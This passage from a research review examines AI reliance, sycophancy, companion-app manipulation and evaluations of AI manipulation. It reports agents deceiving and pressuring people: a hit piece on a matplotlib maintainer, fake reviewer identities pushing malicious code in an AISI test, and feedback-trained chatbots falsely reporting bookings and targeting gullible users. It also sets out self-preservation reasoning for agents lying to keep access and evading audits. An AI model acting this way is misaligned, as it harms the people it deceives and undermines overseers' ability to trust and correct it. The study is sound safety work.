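In the randomised comparisons, people with either voice were a little less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time. But the voices also led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text. Comparing people at equal amounts of use therefore leaves out any dependence a voice might create by increasing use.

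Personal conversations led to slightly less emotional dependence than conversations on freely chosen topics. Among heavier users, impersonal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence. This second result is tentative because it again relies on how much people chose to use the chatbot. If it holds up, an office agent that never asks users about their feelings could still foster dependence.

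The trial also provides little evidence about extreme cases. Average dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, average use was barely above the required five minutes, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day.

### Trials of warmth and flattery

Changing a model's design while keeping everything else the same is a stronger test of whether design creates attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Adding the vector made Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, friendlier and more inclined to talk about itself and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. In the study, 2,028 British adults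 talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The warm versions were initially 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth conversation. Attachment, however, grew over the month. The sadness that participants reported each week about their conversations ending was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Participants felt less understood over the same period. Users of the warm versions also became about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect.

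Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell. But 23% is close to what chance would produce. The classification sorts people into four groups by whether each measure rose or fell, and if both trends were random, about a quarter of people would land in each group.

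The difference between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. Among people who used a warm version and discussed emotional topics, about one extra person in 11 showed it, compared with people who used a cold version and discussed politics.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to it only once. However, the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies, and on average the warm versions did not get clearly more goodbyes than the cold ones. Some of the goodbyes may also have been just politeness.

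Participants rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, and after a month the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. These results matter most for deciding whether attachment is cultivated, because they show that a design choice increased attachment without making the system more useful. A moderate amount of warmth had the largest effect on attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. By the study's measure, the typical model released in 2025 was close to the moderate version.

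Companion chatbots may still help people in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each daily session over a week. Loneliness also fell in the control group, possibly because the daily check-ins felt caring. People could feel relief after each session yet see no benefit after a month.

Flattery is another design choice that could bring people back. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven AI models available in 2025 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and praise them too readily. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

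In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who were told they were justified rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model 8% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Participants often described the flattering model as objective or fair, so many of them probably didn't realise that it would have told them they were justified whatever they had done.

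Cheng and colleagues measured less than the word "dependence" in their paper's title suggests. They asked people, after one conversation, whether they would come back. An intention to use the system more is the weakest of the four kinds of reliance, and nobody checked whether people returned. The experiment also had no neutral version, so the result could mean that flattery attracts people or that criticism drives them away. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, much of the warm versions' early appeal had worn off within a month, and the appeal of flattery might wear off too.

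A flattering agent could still gain leverage over a committee indirectly. Members who trusted it more and doubted themselves less would have less reason to ask an outsider for a second opinion, and after a year they might have nobody else to ask.

### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

Trials show what a design can do, but not what companies have released. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply.

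Five of the six apps replied manipulatively to 37% of goodbyes on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. More than half of these replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker markets for mental wellness, gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, so companion apps evidently don't have to manipulate users who try to leave.

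The study can't show why the other apps behaved as they did. Their owners earn more when people stay longer, but users create the characters on Character.ai, and some may have written clingy ones. A chatbot could also have learned to write clingy replies from romantic fiction in its training data. On Klenk's account, a company that kept such replies because they held users' attention would be manipulating people even if it hadn't designed them.

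De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies worked by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and then choose whether to leave. In a separate experiment, other people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to quit an app that sent it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time people stayed (seconds) | Messages they sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
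|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user was leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that it existed only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer than the neutral one. People stayed because they were curious or because they were annoyed enough to answer back, and they didn't report enjoying it. Guilt didn't explain the effect, even though several of the replies seemed designed to cause it. Of those who kept talking, three-quarters said again that they were leaving, and many were polite about it.

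Staying an extra minute and a half is not dependence, and some of these replies might reduce dependence, since the neediest ones made people much more inclined to quit. Replies that hint at something left to say are more worrying, because they kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit. A company that tested its replies only for their effect on time spent and cancellations would probably choose these. They worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so they don't seem to need an existing bond. Guilt may work differently on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year, but the experiments didn't test this.

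### Reliance in ordinary Claude conversations

Companion apps exist to provide company, so they are a poor guide to general assistants. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Other Claude models rated the conversations, so the researchers didn't need to read users' raw messages.

Researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, hand their moral judgements over to the AI, or let it make personal decisions for them. They called this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript seldom shows whether the person ended up acting against their own values. Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common kind was the risk of false beliefs, at 0.076%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed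 moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The harm was visible in some conversations. In 0.018%, people had taken actions that didn't fit their values, such as sending a partner a message the AI had written and regretting it at once. In 0.048%, they had adopted false beliefs, and most of them expressed no regret. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

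The researchers rated reliance separately. In the most severe cases, people consulted Claude before almost everything they did, even to decide whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages. Some had dismissed therapy or their families as unhelpful. These people seem to have lost alternatives to Claude, but a single conversation can't show why. A person in crisis may have lost touch with friends long before using Claude, and may be better off for having something to talk to.

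Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training models on such ratings could therefore increase reliance, as Carroll and colleagues' work on momentary preferences suggests. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave the more disempowering answer the higher score. But they allow that the users' ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, which training did not create.

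In the same feedback data, the share of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the mix of users who gave feedback may have changed. The rates are also approximate. The classifier's rating was within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can mean a mild case is rated moderate.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

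The clearest case of users resisting the loss of a model involved GPT-4o. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. When the company announced in early 2026 that it would retire the model in February, users campaigned again.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protests as grief over a lost attachment rather than a considered judgement that the new model was worse. Some users' comments fit this interpretation well. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) called the old model "a friend of my heart" and described crying all morning. But another user in the same collection made the ordinary product complaint that the new model reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

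Attachment appears to explain only part of the backlash over the loss of GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts about the backlash and found signs of attachment in 402 (27%). Ninety-three posts (about 6%) expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o and objected to losing it without warning, and paying customers objected to losing the choice of model. A business that has spent months adjusting its prompts to one model has a switching cost whether or not its staff are attached to it.

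The protest was also organised. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the movement by theme and found 6,262 about collective action and another 5,566 about users' rights and AI governance. People who post under a hashtag demanding a model's return are not typical of its users, so these figures can't show how common attachment was.

The case shows that attachment can make a model harder to withdraw. OpenAI reversed a decision about a product it fully controlled, although the complaints about work and choice may have influenced it as much as the grief did. The effect was temporary, since the company retired the model about six months later. OpenAI also had leverage over attached users. It restored the model only for paying customers, so those on the free version had to subscribe or go without it.

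None of this is evidence that GPT-4o was trying to survive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. That could happen without the model aiming for it: developers train a model to please people, some users become attached to it, and they protest when the developers retire it. To show that a model sought this result, an investigator would need evidence about its behaviour, which the protesters' posts can't provide. For example, the model might encourage attachment more when its instructions mention an approaching retirement that users might be able to stop.

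However, the protest may matter more than the model's aims to anyone who wants to be able to switch AI systems off. A committee that knows an agent is misbehaving could still hesitate to end its access if half the staff would be heartbroken to lose it.

### When reliance is reasonable

Many people who rely on AI would say they knowingly chose to because it gives good advice, and some attached users would say much the same. One protester wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to". An outsider who dismisses that as a symptom of manipulation risks the paternalism that Lukes's critics warned about.

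Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. In their view, deferring to someone is disempowering only if it leads the person who defers to false beliefs, to judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. They compare AI systems to doctors, who control patients' access to medicines and shape how patients understand their own health. Medicine manages this risk through ethical training and respect for patients' autonomy, not by telling people to stop seeing doctors.

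The evidence is also consistent with most reliance being harmless. The largest group in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 45% of participants, came to like the chatbot more as they grew more attached to it. Software development, which made up about 40% of the Claude conversations, showed very little disempowerment potential.

The objection is good, but it depends on facts researchers could check. If people rely on an adviser because it is good, they should rely on it less when it gets worse. Researchers could warn participants that the quality of an assistant's advice will vary, lower it in randomly chosen weeks, and see whether people start checking its answers or seek advice elsewhere. People who carried on as before would be relying on the assistant out of habit or attachment, or would be unable to tell good advice from bad.

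Kirk and colleagues' method provides another check because it tests one feature at a time. A feature that makes people more reliant is easy to defend if it also makes them more successful at their work, but harder to defend if it doesn't, especially if the company knew this from its own tests and released it anyway. Records of those tests would be among the most useful an investigator could obtain.

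The largest gap concerns skills and alternatives, which matter most for leverage in an institution. Fang and colleagues measured how much people socialised, which is relevant to whether a chatbot replaces other company. But none of these trials tested how well people could do a task after months of having an AI do it for them, or how long they would take to move to a rival system. Either would be simple to measure in an office. Staff could do a week's scheduling by hand before they start using the agent and again six months later, and someone could time the transfer of records to another system.

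A trial could test whether committees are more likely to renew an agent that keeps no handover notes. Researchers could give 200 committees the same agent for a year, randomly assigning half of the agents to keep full notes and the other half to keep none. Under Heitzig and Potham's proposal, an agent would keep full notes as part of planning for its own failure. Before voting on renewal, every committee would spend two weeks with a rival agent. If both groups then renewed at the same rate, the missing notes would not explain the renewals, and the agent's usefulness would be a likelier explanation. If the committees without notes struggled during the two weeks and renewed far more often, the difference in renewal rates would measure how many renewals the agent had gained by being hard to replace.

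## Whether AI systems manipulate without being told to

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue. The committee's agent would have to start manipulating people without being told to. Theorists have given reasons to expect this from systems that pursue goals, and training experiments and two incidents in 2026 provide some evidence that it happens. In both incidents, AI agents tried to influence people who could block their work.

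### Why a goal-seeking system might choose this route

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, as Turner and colleagues' theorems also suggest. An agent weaker than its operators would lose an open conflict with them, so it would do better to hide any aim they might object to. It would also need people to build its hardware and keep its electricity on until capable robots are common. In an organisation with a strict hierarchy, it might need to influence only the leaders, who could give orders to everyone else.

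Persuasion would also take an AI system little effort. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, point out that an AI system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade, never gets tired, and doesn't worry about its reputation as a person would. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see the patient again for months, but an AI system could send reminders as often as works best. They also doubt that the market will restrain such systems. Companies have a reason to avoid obvious falsehoods, which make a product look unreliable, but less reason to avoid plausible ones that users are unlikely to catch.

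Consent also has advantages over force after the decision. If the agent changes the committee's passwords, the members will know they have lost control and try to get it back, but they have no reason to try if they voted to renew its access. An auditor who asks why the agent is still running will find a proper vote in the minutes, and the members who cast it will probably defend it.

The main counterargument is that manipulation can go wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that some people are harder to persuade than others, and that a failed attempt may reveal part of the plan. Even on a five-member committee, where the agent has to mislead only three members to win the vote, any member could expose the lie. If each member independently has a 10% chance of spotting and reporting the false figure, there is a 41% chance that at least one will.

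An agent could lower that risk by building trust first, or by only slightly pushing someone who is already undecided between two options. Burtell and Woodside give reasons why the agent might still fail. It has no body language or first-hand experience to make it convincing, and people may distrust a new technology or the company behind it, though some people trust machines more than they trust humans.

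The agent may also keep its access longer by being honest. Suppose it permanently loses access the first time the members catch it lying or vote against it. If its lies win every vote unless the members discover them, and they have a 10% chance of doing so each quarter, the agent can expect nine renewals. If it tells the truth and wins 95% of votes, it can expect 19. In this simple case, lying wins more renewals only if the members are less likely to discover a lie than to reject the truth. An agent therefore has little reason to lie if it does good work for people who want it done, but a strong reason if its committee is determined to save money.

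Bengio and colleagues accept that people and AI systems might strike deals that benefit both, but doubt the deals would last. Agreements between people tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. An agent determined to preserve itself would keep an agreement only until it no longer needed people. In the committee's case, an agent that needed just one more renewal would have no reason to care about the 19 it could earn by being honest. An agent about to be replaced by a newer model would also have little to lose.

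This argument is about agents that have lasting goals and plan well ahead, but it doesn't show that developers are building them. A system without lasting goals can still learn to manipulate people if its training rewards answers that happen to be manipulative.

### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbots' answers, much as real users do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

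A chatbot's answers vary at random, so the same question may get a frank reply one time and a slightly more flattering one the next. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more answers like those in the highest-rated conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated ones. The next round started from the retrained chatbot, so a slight tendency to flatter could grow. Nobody told the chatbot to manipulate anyone, but a user who wrongly believed it had served them well could rate it as highly as one it had actually served well.

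One task was to book a ticket with software that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to discourage users from travelling instead, such as by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another task, users told the chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rewarded it for agreeing. It learned to encourage them. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training.

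Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal, so the researchers repeated the second task with only 2% of users rewarding it for this. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions, which suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on it, and gave harmful advice only to them. It still learned to target them when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. It could get the best ratings from both groups only by treating them differently.

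This kind of targeting is hard to detect by sampling. Suppose 1,000 committees use an agent whose maker trains it to win renewals, and 20 of them never check its figures. Training could teach the agent to understate costs only to those 20. An auditor who examined ten committees at random would have less than a one-in-five chance of including any of the 20.

Safety training removed less of this behaviour than the researchers had expected. They mixed standard safety examples into every round, and even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the chatbot still gave much of its harmful advice. But it scored better on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded the problem was solved. The tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original.

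Filtering the training data worked better. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before the chatbot was trained on them. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and it quite often showed a willingness to mislead users for their own benefit. Bernays defended engineered consent in a similar way. However, Williams and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answers.

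These experiments used small models and no real users. Attempts to train the chatbot over up to ten steps did not make it significantly more harmful, apparently because the training was unstable. The results therefore don't show whether ratings could teach an agent to make a committee dependent on it over several months. They also rest on the assumption that at least a few people reward answers that are bad for them.

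Studies of real people support that assumption. Williams and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters on factual and coding questions. In Cheng and colleagues' 2026 experiments, flattery increased people's trust, and in Sharma and colleagues' data, Claude users gave high ratings to disempowering conversations. These findings make it plausible that feedback from real people would teach a model to flatter them and make them dependent. None of them shows that a released chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable users.

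### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a free and widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the agent then looked through his past work and personal information and published a blog post attacking him. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as facts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to the post. The attack didn't work, and the agent later apologised.

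The attack is best classed as pressure. Shambaugh saw it as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent made no threat of the kind Boulding described, because it published the post without first offering to hold it back if Shambaugh accepted the code. Other maintainers who read the agent's second post might still feel threatened and hesitate to reject its next contribution. That post listed lessons the agent had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

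It is less clear whether the agent deceived anyone. Language models often invent details by mistake, and there is no evidence that the agent included these for their effect on readers. Whether it manipulated Shambaugh also depends on the theory of manipulation. On the hidden-influence view it didn't, because he could see exactly what it was doing, but on Noggle's account, trying to make someone feel guilty without good reason is a standard example of manipulation.

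A human may have been behind the attack. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh published a statement from the agent's anonymous operator, who said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, and described giving the agent very little guidance beyond telling it to answer comments without asking first. This account cannot be verified. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted by itself, partly because it had researched and written long posts faster than a person could. He put the chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a human had pretended to be an AI at 5%.

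Even if the operator's statement is true, the agent had received some encouragement to be combative. A file describing its personality included the phrase "scientific programming God" and instructions not to stand down or let humans intimidate it, though also an instruction not to behave obnoxiously. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about standing down had been added, so the agent may have written it. The incident is fairly good evidence that an agent can attack someone without a specific order, but weaker evidence that it would do so without any such encouragement.

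### Fake identities in a security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported a better-documented case in August 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To find out the most the models could do, it let them use the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the challenge that affected or could have affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

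Most of the 19 actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent. It seems to have mistakenly believed that a public software project was connected with the challenge, and it tried to add malicious code to the project. A maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent created fake identities, using one to submit the code and another to vouch for it. It also wrote to the maintainers under invented names.

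When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and had its other identity claim to have checked the code independently. According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, which Willison reproduces, the agent planned to delay this second message so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". A human maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm, but said that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

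The false identities are clear deception. The agent tried to make the maintainer believe that an independent person had reviewed the code, because that belief would make approval more likely. The delay makes sense only as a way to influence the reader, which is the kind of evidence that causal definitions of deception require. AISI also describes the agent as putting pressure on the maintainer, but that pressure depended on the deception, since a reviewer's support wouldn't persuade someone who knew that the reviewer and the author were the same program. AISI's account doesn't mention any threats.

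If the maintainer had approved the code, the project's records would have shown an ordinary approval backed by what looked like an independent review. That approval would have been engineered consent, much like the committee's vote after the false report, and would have failed the disclosure test in the same way.

The main doubt is whether the agent knew that the maintainers were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent reasoning that the website it was using was more likely than not "genuinely real". Yet the agent seems to have decided that the maintainers were part of the test. If it believed they were invented characters in a hacking exercise, deceiving them was not much worse than bluffing at poker, and the incident is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. The incident is still evidence of danger, because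 the maintainers were real whatever the agent believed.

Similar confusion arose in four other incidents that Anthropic assessed. Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

AISI concludes that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people, and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult task. In some runs, an error in AISI's instructions led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. But agents also went outside the challenge in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly, so the error can't be the whole explanation. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive outsiders, an instruction that hadn't previously seemed necessary for models with safety training.

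### A tactic or a lasting aim

In both incidents, an agent tried to influence someone whose approval it needed for a task. By contrast, an agent with a lasting aim to control people would probably keep trying to influence them after finishing its task, and focus especially on anyone who could switch it off.

There is little sign of this in either case. MJ Rathbun apologised and made no other attacks. Its online profile described a mission to "bootstrap my existence by creating value through code", which could suggest an interest in survival but may only have been part of its assigned character. In the AISI test, no agent tried to break out of its isolated environment or attack the institute's own systems. The agent that invented the reviewers focused on strangers who could approve its code rather than the staff who could stop it.

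The evidence therefore fits a tactic better than a lasting aim, but two incidents can't rule out such an aim in other systems. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

The committee could lose control even if its agent manipulates people only as a tactic. Suppose the agent has no interest in power and has been told to finish a project that will take two years. It can't finish without access, and the committee can end that access at any quarterly meeting. The members' approval is then a step in the agent's task, as the software maintainer's was. An agent that deceives whoever can block its work might deceive the members too, and it would have a new reason to do so before each meeting.

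What the committee can do about deception depends on whether the agent deceives only to complete a task or because it wants control for its own sake. In the first case, the committee can make deception less useful by setting tasks that the agent can complete honestly, forbidding it to mislead anyone, and having someone outside the project check its figures. An agent that wanted control would have a reason to look for ways around all three measures. Even in the first case, offering an honest route may not be enough, because in some AISI runs agents had one and still went outside the challenge.

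Better training might also make agents less likely to use such tactics. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models knowing they were being evaluated. If the newer models recognised the test, their good behaviour is poor evidence of how they would treat a real committee.

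## Whether behavioural evaluations can tell manipulation from cooperation

Developers and researchers use behavioural evaluations to try to predict whether an AI model will manipulate people. They give the model chances to manipulate someone and record what it does. In the cheapest design, the model answers a list of prompts and another model scores its answers. In a fuller design, a language model plays the user so that the test covers a whole conversation. Both designs measure propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative tactics. The most expensive design uses real people, and it is the only one that can measure efficacy, or whether the tactics change people's minds or behaviour.

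### Scoring text

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer users against their own intentions, such as making a subscription easy to start but hard to cancel. They wrote 660 prompts meant to draw out six kinds of behaviour, gave each prompt to each model once, and had three of the models judge all the answers. On average, 48% of answers showed the behaviour being tested, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

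The most common behaviour, at 79%, was "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. This category matters most to a committee whose agent drafts the minutes. Attempts to keep users by posing as a friend appeared in 77% of the relevant answers, and sycophancy in 13%.

These figures aren't rates for ordinary use, because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke bad answers. One of the six categories, harmful generation, also covers misleading stories that users asked for, and writing one doesn't manipulate the user who requested it. A model's answers also can't show what its developers intended, although Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. The Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two judges about Gemini models promoting Google.

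A judge that sees only text also can't spot a well-written lie. If the committee's agent reports that renewal is free, the sentence reads the same whether it is true or false, and only someone who can check the accounts can tell which it is.

Newer benchmarks use longer conversations but still depend on a judge's interpretation. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models for 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 scenarios, and acknowledged that judging covert strategies "inherently involves subjective interpretation". *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a model that ranked well on one task did not reliably rank well on another, so a committee can't safely choose its agent from a benchmark ranking. The highest rates of manipulation in that study appeared only when the prompt explicitly permitted it, which the instructions of released products seldom do.

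### Simulated users

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested whether models would argue for harmful things when told to. They gave a model a statement and told it to persuade a user who initially disagreed. GPT-4o played the user, and another copy of GPT-4o judged whether each of the model's messages was an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements ranged from harmless opinions to incitement to violence.

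On the most harmful topics, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 cases. When the researchers asked it to help with the same acts directly, it refused all 100 times. Its safety training evidently covered requests for help much better than requests to persuade someone to do harm.

The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages, which is good enough for counting attempts, but it could not reliably grade their intensity. When the researchers told models to persuade at one of 100 levels of intensity, the judge identified GPT-4o's level about 2% of the time. This is a problem if manipulation is a matter of degree, as Cohen thinks.

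Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the most harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length, while its predecessor did so 35% of the time. A developer can therefore train this behaviour out of a model, but a newer model won't necessarily show less of it.

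GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time when asked to argue for conspiracy theories or for statements about weakening human control over AI, though earlier models had hardly refused at all. This is worrying, but it shows how readily models obey. Kowal and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model that follows an explicit instruction from one that quietly builds up a user's trust for its own ends, and they tested only the first.

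Their measure also doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest argument, since it counts any content apparently meant to shape someone's beliefs. Every model they compared argued for every harmless statement. If an agent told the committee the truth about a worthwhile project, the measure would count that as an attempt to persuade too.

### The Google DeepMind study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026), a study for Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

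Each person did one of three tasks. Some considered a public policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, received one-sided information, and gave their view again. They could then act on that view, for example by signing a petition, donating part of their bonus, or giving up part of it for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

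The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first talked to Gemini, which had a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and was told to use particular manipulative tactics. The second also talked to Gemini, which had the same covert goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The third read cards that argued for one side.

A separate model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and attempts to blame or malign another group. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the covert goal.

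More cues did not reliably produce more influence. The following percentages, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios, are the share of people who switched to the side that Gemini or the cards promoted, among those who began on the other side.

| Task | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini with a covert goal only | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
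| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy task, manipulation instructions more than tripled the rate of cues, but the difference between 46% and 49% could easily be chance, as could the difference in finance. The instructions clearly helped only in health, where Gemini with just a covert goal did no better than the cards.

Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 40% of people in each Gemini group signed the petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. Both Gemini groups were also more willing to invest their bonus. Neither version clearly increased donations or sales of the supplement.

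Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure propensity and efficacy separately. They also found that people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned others or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear because people were already resisting.

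The cue counts are uncertain. The model that counted the cues was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ordinary people's agreement with the experts was slightly below 0. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy than either number, since the same model scored both.

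The comparisons between tasks and countries need similar care. Gemini looked weakest in health partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive, which may be because they took the form of reviews by other users. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States on 22 of 24 comparisons. But those comparisons combined people who had talked to Gemini with people who had read cards, so they show that the populations behaved differently, not necessarily that Gemini affected them differently.

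### The missing honest adviser

Every AI that participants talked to in the Google DeepMind study had a covert goal. The cards were one-sided too, so the experiment compares a slanted conversation with slanted reading. It can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of talking to any well-informed assistant. In finance, for instance, Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with technical details. An honest adviser might have led nearly as many people to switch funds, or far fewer.

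The researchers included an honest version in a supplementary test with simulated participants. When Gemini was instructed to help the person reach a decision, the judge found manipulative cues in 1.9% of its responses. The figure was 22.3% when Gemini had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate. This is fair evidence that a covert goal alone makes a model's language more manipulative. It doesn't show how that language affects people's decisions, because the participants were simulated.

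The simulated conversations also contained at least twice as many cues as the real ones. Simulated participants may argue differently from people, and the researchers could give Gemini harsher instructions when no human would read the results. Either way, a rate measured with simulated users is a poor estimate of the rate real users would encounter.

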